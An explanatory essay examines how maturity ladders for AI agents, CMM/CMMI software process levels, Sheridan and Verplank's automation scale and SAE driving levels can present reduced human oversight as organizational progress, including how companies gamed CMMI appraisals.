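# How maturity models frame reduced human oversight as organizational progress

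## What maturity ladders rank, and what human oversight consists of

A maturity model is a numbered series of levels for judging how capable an organization is at something, such as writing software, buying supplies or protecting its computers. The levels run from little ability at the bottom to full mastery at the top. The model's designers write criteria for each level, and an assessor or the organization itself compares current practice with those criteria, assigns a level and works out what to improve next. IT management alone had more than a hundred such models by the mid-2000s. Vendors, consultants and researchers now publish them for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as changing records or paying out money.

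On some of these ladders, a company rises as its staff do less. One example is *What Is an Enterprise AI Maturity Model?*, from the software vendor Ampcome. At its level 4, an agent may pay refunds of under $10,000 by itself, and a person approves anything larger. Level 5 is the "pinnacle of maturity", where someone simply says "Handle this" and the system detects the issues. The label for level 5 still includes the word "governed", so Ampcome evidently expects the agent to follow some rules. But a manager who reads the two descriptions in order could fairly conclude that the remaining approvals keep the company from reaching the top. The level number doesn't show whether dropping them would be an improvement, which depends on how often the agent misjudges large refunds, whether anyone would notice, and whether the company could get the money back.

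Maturity ladders that rank less human involvement as more mature may lead companies to give up oversight they would otherwise have kept. The ladders may also only describe a change that lower costs and better technology would bring anyway. To tell these possibilities apart, one has to know what "higher" means on a given ladder and which part of oversight a company removes as it moves up.

### Names, orders and rankings of merit

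On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like the numbers of bus routes. On an ordinal scale, they also give an order, as with hurricane categories, where a 5 has stronger winds than a 4. The order doesn't show how far apart the steps are, so an average of several ordinal scores ("we are at 3.4") looks more precise than it is. A ranking of merit adds the claim that higher is better, which doesn't follow from the order alone, since a higher hurricane category is worse.

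Maturity models are built on the claim that higher levels are better, but the basis for this claim is often unclear. The levels may represent the path designers expect organizations to take, the one they would like them to take, or the one organizations typically take, and a staircase diagram does not show which. Some designers fix the number and order of the levels before writing the criteria, so they assume the direction before assessing any organization. Others collect observed practices and group them into levels, which gives the order some basis in data but does not establish that every organization should aim for the top.

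The advice that comes with a maturity ladder often treats the levels as steps to climb in order. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* suggests that a company choose one or two priority areas and focus on moving from its current level to the next. Microsoft also notes that the right target level depends on the company's goals and constraints, so not every company is meant to reach the top, but the recommended movement is still upward.

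### Process maturity, autonomy and the ladders that combine them

Many ladders rank process maturity: how well an organization defines, measures and improves its way of working. The best known is CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration), which began in software development. A recent one for AI agents is the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels across twelve areas of governance. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports that the model's evidence links higher maturity to fewer risk incidents and less "sprawl", such as agents that staff run without the company's knowledge. That evidence comes from simulations, so it only weakly supports claims about real companies. Still, a higher level on such a ladder means more control over the machines, and a company could reach the top while its staff approve every action.

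Other ladders, such as the familiar driving levels from the standards body SAE International, classify autonomy, or how much of a task a machine does without a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as its ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance, and reproduces a scale on which a system at level 5 performs all tasks "without oversight or control". The compendium also links risks to levels, with over-reliance at level 1 and targeted manipulation through recommendations and advertising at level 2. Such a scale may help people decide what to guard against, but it doesn't rank systems by merit.

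The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants autonomy levels for roughly that purpose. Companies use the word "agent" both for a chatbot whose suggestions a person reviews and for a system that changes running software or moves money without anyone approving individual actions. Boards, regulators and insurers can hardly assess a deployment's risk if they cannot tell which kind it is.

An autonomy level is also partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes one example agent, keeps its model, tools and working environment fixed, and shows how a developer could place it at any of five levels by changing the user's role. The paper describes its aim as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". When a company stops requiring human approval for an agent's refunds, the agent's permissions change but its abilities stay the same. The company makes that decision, though better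 technology may make it more attractive.

Combined ladders order their levels by autonomy, as autonomy scales do, and treat higher levels as better, as maturity models do. An organization therefore ranks as more mature the less its machines depend on people. In programming, Dan Shapiro's Five Levels run from manual work at level 0 to the "Dark Factory" at level 5. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes these levels as widely adopted in industry discussion and centered on how much AI can do without human involvement. It also lists an exception, AI-MM SET, which scores autonomy, controls and governance separately because its designer considers more autonomy without stronger controls a risk rather than progress.

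Writers disagree on whether autonomy scales count as maturity models. *The CASE Framework* groups consultants' autonomy ladders with governance models and calls them all process maturity models. *AgentStripes* (2026) lists autonomy scales separately, on the grounds that they do not measure engineering quality. The separation seems right, because a single score that rises with both procedure and autonomy cannot distinguish a company that has excellent procedures but deliberately restricts its agents from one that gives them wide autonomy without any procedures. *AgentStripes* also found no maturity model for agents that reports how reliable its own level assignments are, so it is mostly unknown whether two assessors would give the same company the same level.

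### What people do when they oversee a machine

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what a machine does, together with their use of that ability. For an agent that pays refunds it includes at least these roles:

- Setting goals: someone decides what the agent is for and within what limits, for instance the refund policy and the $10,000 ceiling.
- Per-action approval: a clerk agrees before each payment goes out.
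- Monitoring: the agent pays, and a supervisor watches the payments as they happen and can step in.
- Exception handling: people deal only with the cases that the agent passes to them, say a claim that conflicts with the order history.
- Later audit: someone reviews finished payments, all of them or a sample, and corrects the mistakes.
- The power to stop: someone can suspend the agent or remove its access, and knows how.

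A company can withdraw people from one of these roles and strengthen another. Suppose clerks approve several hundred refunds a day, skimming most of the requests. The company ends the approvals, lowers the agent's spending limit, has two of the clerks audit a random sample every afternoon, and gives them a switch that halts all payments. People now do less, but oversight has probably improved. Suppose a second company also ends the approvals, but moves the clerks to other work and changes nothing else. Both companies have reduced human involvement, and both would move up by the same amount on a ladder that counts only approvals.

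Unlike the other roles, exception handling works only if the agent, or a rule around it, recognizes a case as exceptional. An agent that is confidently wrong does not pass the case to a human. A fixed threshold like Ampcome's is cruder, but it does not depend on how well the agent judges its own reliability.

Statistics on oversight also tend to combine these roles. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace in which people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. That suggests people still do a good deal of checking that a ladder could discourage. But the figure, as cited, does not separate approval before an action from audit after it. If it fell to 40%, companies might have cut oversight, or they might have replaced rushed approvals with careful sampling.

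Engineers often use three phrases for these roles. A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for that person before it acts, "on the loop" when the machine goes ahead while the person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when no person takes part while it acts. The phrases describe a person's place in the procedure, so someone can be formally in the loop without overseeing the machine in practice. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), an article on driving automation, cites research going back to the 1950s which found that people cannot keep up monitoring for long periods. They lose track of the situation, accept the machine's judgment too readily and eventually lose the skill to take over.

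Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Operators at the time were usually still responsible for abnormal conditions, a role now called exception handling. If Bainbridge was right, moving people from approval to exception handling makes their remaining work rarer and harder, and they need more support to do it well.

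### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

The practice of placing human and machine control on a single scale owes much to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors. Work of this kind already mixed the oversight roles. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, start it with one button, and take back control by pulling on the stick. The operator set the goal, watched the arm and could stop it, but did not approve each movement.

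Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels of control. The table paraphrases a later summary of them from *Automation* (2003), a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
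| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a limited time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report necessary | Learns what the machine chooses to report |
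| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | Nothing |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 1 to level 4, the machine gives more and more help with choosing. Levels 5 and 6 differ in the permission the machine needs, since at level 5 it acts only if the person approves and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upward the machine acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what the person gets to know. The scale leaves out goal setting and later audit, so two agents can both be rated level 7 even if one company studies every report and the other never opens them. A level 4 system is supposed to leave the choice to staff, but if company rules oblige them to follow its suggestion, it is in effect deciding for them.

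In the FAA's standard, the levels have the same order as in the table, but the best level depends on the task, and level 10 is not the goal. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers not to automate beyond level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. It accepts high levels for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk, and it requires that people be able to take manual control if the automation fails. Ampcome's $10,000 threshold follows similar reasoning, but Ampcome places it one level below the top.

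In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. A refund agent might collect the order history and assess the claim without help, leave the decision to a clerk, and then make the payment itself. A single rating for the whole task would not show that three stages are highly automated while the decision still depends on the clerk's judgment.

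Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that even after the refinement to four stages, the underlying message was that full automation is the goal. He would rather plot human control and automation on separate axes. Sheridan does not seem to have intended that message. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that the published level descriptions had, surprisingly, "been taken more seriously than were expected". According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan added in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

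However, designers do not necessarily read the scale as it was intended. According to Shneiderman, many articles and textbooks, including one of Shneiderman's own, repeated the single line, and designers came to believe that they had to pick a point on it and give up human control to gain automation. This is a participant's recollection, not a survey of designers, but Shneiderman admits to having helped spread the idea.

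## CMMI: how a measure of process control became a sales requirement

Sheridan and Verplank's scale concerned how an operator and a machine divide a task. The idea that an organization can be mature came instead from attempts to manage quality in factories and later in software. Its best-known version, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), rated how well a company controlled its programmers' work.

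### From a purchasing problem to five levels

In the 1980s the US Air Force was buying more and more software from contractors and had trouble choosing among them. Carnegie Mellon University had opened the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in December 1984 with Department of Defense money, and the Air Force told the institute to make helping with purchasing its first priority. Watts Humphrey, a former head of software development at IBM, joined in 1986. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalls a study of 17 large software purchases. All 17 were late, by about 75% on average, so a four-year contract took seven years. The study covered every large system the Air Force division had, so there was no good contractor in the group to select. Humphrey concluded that the SEI should find out what competent developers did differently.

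Humphrey's group wrote about a hundred questions for buyers to ask. The list was supposed to include only practices with evidence linking them to good performance, though Humphrey admits that the evidence was mostly personal experience at IBM. The SEI released a questionnaire in 1987, and contractors soon learned how to pass it. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for the magazine *CIO*, quotes Jesse Martak, who had led a development group at the defense contractor Westinghouse, as saying it was "easy to cram for the test".

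The five levels go back to a quality grid that the management writer Philip Crosby published in 1979, with stages running from "Uncertainty" to "Certainty". Humphrey's colleagues at IBM adapted the grid to software, and Humphrey took their version to the SEI, which published the full CMM in 1991. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) set out the revised edition. CMMI, which combined the CMM with related models, replaced it in the mid-2000s. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and governance, now owns CMMI. Version 3.0, released in 2023, added data management, people management and virtual work.

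### What each level demands

The table follows the 1993 model, with CMMI's current names in brackets where they differ. CMMI also has a level 0, for organizations whose work may not get finished.

| Level | What the organization does | What its managers can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | Improvises, and depends on able individuals | Requirements going in and a product coming out |
| 2 Repeatable (Managed) | Plans each project, tracks cost and schedule, controls changes | Progress at agreed milestones |
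| 3 Defined | Documents a standard process, trains staff in it and adapts it to each project | The tasks inside each project |
| 4 Managed (Quantitatively Managed) | Sets numerical quality goals and measures both the product and the process | Measured progress, with more exact forecasts |
| 5 Optimizing | Traces defects to their causes and tries out improvements under control | The likely effect of changing the process |

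Levels 2 to 5 of the 1993 model contain 18 "key process areas", such as project planning at level 2 and peer review at level 3. Each area has several goals, and to get a level's rating an organization must meet every goal at that level and the levels below it. A company that measures everything but doesn't train its staff can't rise above level 2, because training is a level 3 area.

The levels are in this order because each is argued to depend on the one before. If every project works in its own way, measurements from different projects can't be compared, so a standard process has to come before measurement. If results vary widely for no known reason, managers can't tell whether a change has helped, so control has to come before improvement. Paulk and colleagues accept that a level 1 company can benefit from a higher-level practice, such as peer review, but they call skipping levels counterproductive.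 They expected the move from level 1 to level 2 to take up to several years, and each later move about two years.

When the SEI wrote the model, it had less evidence for the upper levels than for the lower ones, and the upper levels were closer to a hypothesis than to a record of how companies develop. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) presented the levels as phases that real organizations had gone through, and reported preliminary tests on some 35 projects in ten organizations. Six years later, Paulk and colleagues still described levels 4 and 5 as "relatively unknown territory". They had defined these levels by analogy with other industries and from the few software examples they could find.

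### Higher levels add people who check

None of the five levels counts the absence of people as an achievement. Humphrey's conditions for leaving level 1 include management oversight, the 1987 report's term for senior managers reviewing and approving every major development plan before the company commits to it. The company also needs an independent group, 5% to 10% the size of the development organization, to check whether developers work the way they are supposed to. To reach level 3, it adds a group that works only on improving the process, with 1% to 2% as many people as there are developers and preferably no fewer than four. A company with 200 developers would need 10 to 20 people for the first group and about four for the second.

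Automation has a limited role near the top of the framework. Humphrey wanted companies to collect process data automatically before they moved to level 5, because people who collect it by hand make mistakes and leave things out. Managers would then use the data to decide where to direct effort. In Humphrey's example, finding and fixing a bug takes one to four working hours if people inspect the code, and 15 to 20 if they rely on testing. A company that knew this would have its programmers spend more time inspecting one another's code. *The SEI Process*, a summary table of the framework, lists automated data gathering at level 5 but describes the process as still human-intensive.

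As a company rises through the levels, it depends less on particular people. A level 1 project succeeds through the heroics of a few, and its methods are lost when they leave. At higher levels, the methods are supposed to outlast the people who devised them. In the CMM, another trained person still replaces the one who leaves, but a later designer could easily confuse depending less on particular people with needing fewer people.

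The CMM is only partly comparable to machine oversight, because it covers how managers oversee programmers and doesn't rate how much of the work machines do. A company using the refund agent from the previous section would get credit under the CMM's criteria for documenting its refund policy, measuring how many payments are wrong and tracing the errors to a cause, whether or not clerks approve each payment.

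CMMI's owners kept this meaning when they extended the model to AI in June 2026 with AI Maturity (AIM), which has its own appraisal. According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, AIM adds AI content to all 31 of CMMI's practice areas and responds to a lack of repeatable processes, accountability and performance controls in companies that adopt AI. Its eight domains include safety, security and people, but not autonomy. The announcement is promotional and gives no results from the pilot appraisals. One of the pilots covered IBM Consulting, which sponsored the group that wrote the AI content.

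### How an appraisal works

A company gets an official level through an appraisal. Under the old CMM, a lead appraiser trained and authorized by the SEI headed a team of usually three to seven people from inside the company. They examined a supposedly representative 10% to 30% of its software projects, looked for proof that staff followed the required practices, and interviewed managers and developers in confidence. This took one to three weeks, and the appraisal alone cost about $100,000. The team members had to judge colleagues while their employer hoped for a certain level. One appraiser told Koch that management at one company had coached all the developers on their answers. The appraiser stopped the interviews, began choosing people on the spot, and found that the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching.

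The current procedure for a full "benchmark" appraisal gives the company less say over the sample:

1. The company defines the organizational unit it wants rated, for instance one development center, and lists the unit's projects.
2. The lead appraiser submits the list to the CMMI Institute between 35 and 60 days before the appraisal itself.
3. The institute's computer system draws a random sample. The lead appraiser may reject the first draw and the second, but not the third.
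4. A certified lead appraiser and a team of four or more examine how the sampled projects and support functions carry out CMMI's practices.
5. The team assigns a level to the unit, and the company can have the result published.

CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), a policy in force since January 2019, sets the rules for sampling projects. The company's sponsor may ask for a particular project to be included, and the appraiser may add others from the original list. If the third sample is unacceptable, the only option is to open a new appraisal and wait through the notice period again.

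A CMMI rating applies to the appraised unit, which is often a small part of a company. Carnegie Mellon University (2005) reports 977 appraisals between April 2002 and August 2005, covering 3,686 projects, or fewer than four per appraisal. The 878 appraised organizations belonged to 206 companies, an average of more than four separately appraised units per company.

### What happened when buyers required a level

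Humphrey had warned in 1987 against using process data to compare projects or individuals. He argued that the data becomes unreliable once managers use it to judge people, because few people can be trusted to report accurately on their own performance. The staff of one IBM laboratory had agreed to an assessment only after Humphrey's team spent a day assuring them that it would not report on them. But the Air Force wanted ratings to choose contractors, so the SEI's model had to serve both companies privately looking for their own weaknesses and buyers comparing suppliers.

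By 2004, many US government agencies required bidders to have reached at least maturity level 3. Companies that sent software work abroad, especially to India, often looked for level 5, which the chief information officer of Guardian Life Insurance called "a condition of getting into the game". Getting from level 1 to level 5 took seven years on average, and building the process cost many times more than the appraisal. The head of one Indian supplier that claimed level 5 said fewer than a tenth of customers asked for proof.

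Koch describes how some companies and appraisers responded. An appraiser whom he calls Jane Smith recalled visiting a company that was plainly at level 1 and wanted to bid for defense contracts. An executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but the other appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. Another appraiser said that consulting firms in China promised clients a level and then expected the appraiser to award it. In 2003 an offshore supplier told a Chicago company that it was at level 4, although nobody had ever appraised it.

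More often, companies applied a genuine rating too widely. Every service company that Koch interviewed claimed its level for the whole company, although appraisers had looked at only 10% to 30% of its projects. The companies could argue that a sample of projects should show how the others work, because from level 3 upward everyone is supposed to use the same standard process. But some Indian suppliers were hiring 50 or 60 developers a week, others might have bought companies that no one had appraised, and no rule required a new appraisal after such changes. An SEI official denied that anyone claimed a level for a whole organization, but Koch found four companies in a news database that advertised "enterprise CMM 5".

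Humphrey was not surprised, and told Koch that if a measure is as simple as a number and "lots of money is involved, someone's going to cheat". Koch's interviews, some of them anonymous, establish that people sold ratings but not how often. The SEI acknowledged only one recent case of an appraiser losing a license over an improper rating, but it did not monitor what companies claimed, so that figure does not show how common cheating was either.

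Even an honestly earned level 5 rating describes a company's procedures and doesn't guarantee good software. Koch cites a survey in which Reasoning, a company that inspected code automatically, examined 89 applications. On average, companies that placed themselves on a CMM level had as many defects in their code as companies that did not, and those at level 5 had the most. Reasoning then returned the code for repair and tested it again, and only the code from the CMM companies had improved.

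The companies in the survey reported their own levels, some of which may have been false, and differences in the size or difficulty of the applications could explain part of the result. If the result holds, it fits what the model rates. Companies with a defined process didn't produce cleaner code at the first attempt, but they seem to have been better at acting on faults once someone had pointed them out, which is a large part of what oversight is for.

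### Why companies adopted the model, and how it felt to work under it

In *Systematic review of organizational motivations for adopting CMM-based SPI*, Staples and Niazi (2008) gathered the reasons companies gave for adopting software process improvement (SPI) in more than forty studies. Companies usually wanted better products or project performance, and most did not cite winning contracts. They mentioned customers infrequently and employees very rarely. Staples and Niazi could not show that reasons varied with company size.

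This weakens the idea that the CMM was mainly a way to win contracts, though perhaps less than it seems to. A company that bought its level is unlikely to take part in a study of process improvement. Managers who wanted both better software and more contracts may also have preferred to mention the software. The review is good evidence that many adopters took improvement seriously, but weaker evidence that buyers' requirements had little influence on them.

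*Enabling Process Discipline* (Adler, McGarry et al., 2005) suggests that the two motives can support each other. It draws on interviews with developers and managers in two units that had reached level 5 at Computer Sciences Corporation, an IT services company. The higher levels brought considerable paperwork, yet team members usually felt that the discipline helped them work and did not find it coercive. One of the study's four conditions for success is a strong enough strategic reason to seek certification. The others are lasting management commitment, broad staff participation in designing the processes, and efforts to win developers over. Because both units reached level 5, the study can't show how developers felt in companies that gave up or adopted the processes only for show.

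*CMMI Contenders, CMMI Pretenders* (Hefner, 2007) contrasts companies that adapt the practices to their own work with "pretenders" that do just enough to convince an appraiser. Hefner was then a process director at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. A pretender announces a target level for the year without knowing what reaching it will take. When the target proves too ambitious, management limits the effort to a few "cherry-picked" projects, and the staff get bureaucracy with little benefit. This is a practitioner's judgment, with no count of either group, but it would explain how the interviews at Computer Sciences Corporation and Koch's stories can both be accurate. Some companies used the requirement as a reason to improve, but another possible response was to pursue the number for its own sake, which the software tester James Bach had called "level envy".

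### What has been done about false ratings

In 2004 a buyer could hardly check a company's claimed maturity level. The SEI kept records of appraisals but would not release them, and one of its managers told Koch that the institute was a research group, not a police force. With the move to CMMI, the SEI began reviewing every appraisal for irregularities. It also required appraisers to file a statement of which projects and parts of the organization they had examined, but the appraised company could keep that statement private.

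In 2006 the SEI tightened its sampling rules. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training, Module 3* (2006) gives the example of a minimum number of projects to be examined closely. Companies still helped choose the projects, and a presentation by the Business Transformation Institute warned that a sample of only good projects would arouse suspicion. Random selection, introduced in 2019, removed most of that choice. An appraiser who breaks the sampling rules can lose certification, and the CMMI Institute can reject the result or remove it from its public list.

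That list lets buyers check a company's claim, and it has exposed forgeries. *False CMMI Certification* says the CMMI Institute frequently receives reports of certificates that match no appraisal on record. Most come from firms with no CMMI credentials, and some are genuine certificates that a company has altered. Less often, an authorized appraiser or partner firm has awarded a level without any appraisal, and the institute has ended their certifications and agreements. The institute issues no certificates and advises its partners not to issue them either. The frequent forgeries suggest that a level is still worth faking, and the institute has encouraged companies to use published results to choose suppliers and assess competitors.

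The random draw also selects only from the unit that the company puts forward. A supplier can still submit its best development center, earn level 5 there honestly, and give a customer's project to a team somewhere else. Koch advised buyers to ask whether the project managers who went through the appraisal will run their project, and that advice still applies.

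## SAE driving levels: how a classification came to be read as a route

Unlike a CMMI level, which an organization gets through an appraisal, an SAE level describes one function of a car, such as automatic parking, and the manufacturer assigns it. SAE's standard, J3016, classifies these functions by how a person and the machine divide the driving. SAE first published it in January 2014 and issued the current edition in September 2026. People often read the levels as stages on the way to a car that needs no human driver, although SAE denies that they rank anything by merit. Designers of similar scales for telecom networks and programming have since borrowed the structure of SAE's levels.

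### Four questions behind six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, separates the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens on it, who takes over when something fails, and under what conditions the function works. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain, which can include road type, weather, light and geographic area.

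| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
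| 4 High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The person's duties change most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system may steer and brake for an hour, but the driver has to keep watching the road because the system will miss some events. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond when the system signals that they must take over. At level 4, the system deals with failures itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. In the terms used earlier for refund agents, the person monitors at level 2, handles exceptions at level 3 and is a passenger at level 4.

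Levels 4 and 5 divide the work the same way and differ only in where the system can drive. So the SAE levels, like Sheridan and Verplank's, measure different things at different points. SAE acknowledges that a person's role and the driving conditions are independent, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 function that works on open roads in bad weather needs much more capable technology.

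### One car at five levels

A level applies to a function of the car, and only while that function is switched on. SAE International gives the example of a single car that offers functions at several levels. Suppose its owner drives out of the garage by hand, at level 0, and then turns on adaptive cruise control, which is level 1. On the highway, a level 2 function also steers. When traffic slows to a crawl, a level 3 function takes over, and the owner can stop watching the road until the jam clears. At the office, the owner gets out and a level 4 function parks the car. These functions may share much of the same hardware, but calling the vehicle "a level 4 car" would be misleading for almost the entire trip.

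The level also reflects what the manufacturer intends. SAE holds that no set of tests can establish a function's level, and that poor performance, by the machine or the person, does not automatically change it. A level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. A function that a company designs for level 4 keeps that level during road tests, even if a test driver supervises every mile. A car's level therefore doesn't show whether anyone is overseeing it.

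The US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE levels in September 2016 and let manufacturers classify their own vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would review a manufacturer's choice and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. This review is a much lighter check than a CMMI appraisal.

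### How the scale got its top level

Two government schemes preceded SAE's. In 2013 an expert group at BASt, the German Federal Highway Research Institute, described five levels from "driver only" to "full automation". A fully automated car would detect the limits of its own system and bring itself to a safe state. NHTSA published levels 0 to 4 the same year. SAE largely adopted the German levels, according to the 2018 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions*, but renamed the top one "high automation" and added a sixth, level 5, for a car with no limits on where it can drive.

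SAE had a sensible reason for limiting level 5 to cars that can drive everywhere. It did not want companies to call a car fully automated if it worked only at low speed in one city center, because a person who can't drive could not rely on such a car for every trip. Templeton (2018), in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, accepts that level 5 is a useful reminder that real driverless cars don't go everywhere. But Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving car project, also calls it a science fiction goal that nobody really plans to reach, since handling every road isn't worth the cost.

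The addition of level 5 placed a hypothetical car above all the real ones. In 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, doubted that anyone would ever achieve level 5 because he thought driverless cars would always have some constraint. A driverless taxi service that operates safely in one city is still one level below the top of SAE's scale, though the company may have no good reason to go further.

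### Names, order and merit in the standard

The 2018 edition describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and says they imply no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so level 4 is not "better" than level 2. The 2021 edition repeats this. But the levels do have an order. From level 1 to level 4 the system takes over more and more of the person's work, and level 5 then removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE couldn't swap the numbers 2 and 4 without losing that order, as it could if they were only names. Its claim that the order doesn't rank merit is easier to defend.

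SAE has not been consistent, however, about whether the levels form a progression. Its summary of the first edition said that they implied no particular order of market introduction. Yet *Automated Driving*, a report on the same edition in the trade magazine OEM Off-Highway, lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the edition's features. The 2018 edition uses almost the same phrase to describe what SAE added to the German scheme. Shortly before saying that the levels do not imply merit, it explains that a level 5 function would not automatically be "demoted" to level 4 if it met a road it couldn't handle.

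Half a year later SAE redrew its chart of the levels for consumers. SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019) gives as one reason the need to explain how the levels relate to consumers' "increased safety and convenience". A car buyer could understandably conclude from this that a higher level is safer, but that would be a misreading of the standard.

SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* changes the short descriptions that introduce the levels. The earlier names ran from "partial" through "high" to "full", which suggested a progression towards completeness. The new descriptions give more detail about what people have to do. Level 2, for instance, is driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions. SAE made the change to help people understand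 the differences between levels, and it warns that the document is not a safety standard. The new wording suggests a goal less strongly, although the levels are still numbered from 0 to 5.

### Conditions in place of levels

Criticism of driving levels began soon after the levels were introduced. In the MIT thesis *Driverless Dreams*, Stayton (2015) objected to the common idea that complete autonomy is the most valuable future for cars, or the only one worth discussing. Stayton argued that taxonomies such as NHTSA's leave out designs in which people and machines work together.

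In 2020 two social researchers who had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars argued that SAE's levels support a myth that automation increases along a line, that it directly replaces human work and that more of it is better. The US Defense Science Board had made a related complaint about military levels in 2012. The researchers also argued that the levels draw attention to what is inside the car, such as sensors and computing power. Detailed maps, connections between vehicles and changes to the road get less attention, although they may matter as much. For example, London's Docklands Light Railway has run without onboard drivers since 1987 using fairly simple automation, because its tracks are closed to other traffic.

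The researchers advised against using numbered levels at all, since numbers suggest an order of difficulty and value, and proposed that developers describe the conditions of operation instead. At the time, people applied the label "level 4" both to Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and to slow shuttles on a separate route at Heathrow Airport, though the two had little in common. A description of conditions would cover where each vehicle runs, what it needs from the road and from other road users, what people do to keep it working, and whether it is on trial or in regular service.

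SAE already considers a description of a function at levels 1 to 4 incomplete unless it gives both the level and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the function is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather. In practice people repeat the number and leave out the domain, probably because "level 4" is easier to fit in a headline than a list of conditions. A replacement for the levels would do better only if it were nearly as short or had legal force, like the categories for automated vehicles in British law.

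The researchers' larger claim, that the levels are directing innovation toward more autonomy, is harder to establish. They base it on their contact with developers and on how the industry talks. But companies had a strong reason to remove the driver even without the levels, since a driverless taxi saves a wage. The levels may have made that aim look like the natural end of a technical process rather than a business decision. It would be hard to make the comparison needed to show that they also changed what companies built.

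### What a shared vocabulary is worth

The chair of SAE's committee defended the standard in an interview with the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). The chair said that J3016 is a convention that could have been different, but that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that without it critics "couldn't even be having these arguments". The critics' own texts support this to some extent, because the shared vocabulary makes it clear what the two sides disagree about. In 2020, researchers argued that a test car that needs a safety driver can be level 3 at most, while SAE insists that the car keeps the level its designers intend.

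Everyday terms are much less clear than the SAE levels. People use "self-driving" for a car with nobody at the wheel, for one whose driver is resting and for one that only helps with steering. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is whether the driver may look away from the road, which is about the most important thing for a driver to know. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with giving engineers common terms and, later, with recognizing people's roles in automated driving, but SAE published the report for the standard's tenth anniversary and is not a neutral judge of its own work.

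Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. Drivers see them in the media and consider them when buying a car, while manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate inside and outside their organizations. Specialized terms made communication more efficient, but the standard did not match what these groups understood or needed it to address. Kim and colleagues recommend revising it, though they say a clearly better taxonomy is far from easy to propose.

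This is a good argument for precise terms, but not for numbering them. SAE also groups levels 1 and 2 as "driver support" and levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving". Those names indicate whether a person is still driving, without making either group sound like a step toward the other.

### What carmakers built

Many companies did not go through the levels in order, as they should have if the levels were a route. Templeton points out that the Navia, a slow shuttle with no driver controls, was on sale before Tesla's Autopilot. By SAE's definitions, the shuttle was level 4 and Autopilot was level 2. Google had considered a highway car that would sometimes need a human driver, but turned to a driverless city taxi instead. Most newcomers also went straight to driverless cars and used little of the existing driver-assistance technology.

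According to Templeton, established carmakers loved the idea of a progression because their expertise was in driver assistance, and the levels implied that it would give them a lead in driverless cars too. This is one participant's view of the industry, but it suggests how treating levels as a progression can appeal to companies already working at the lower ones.

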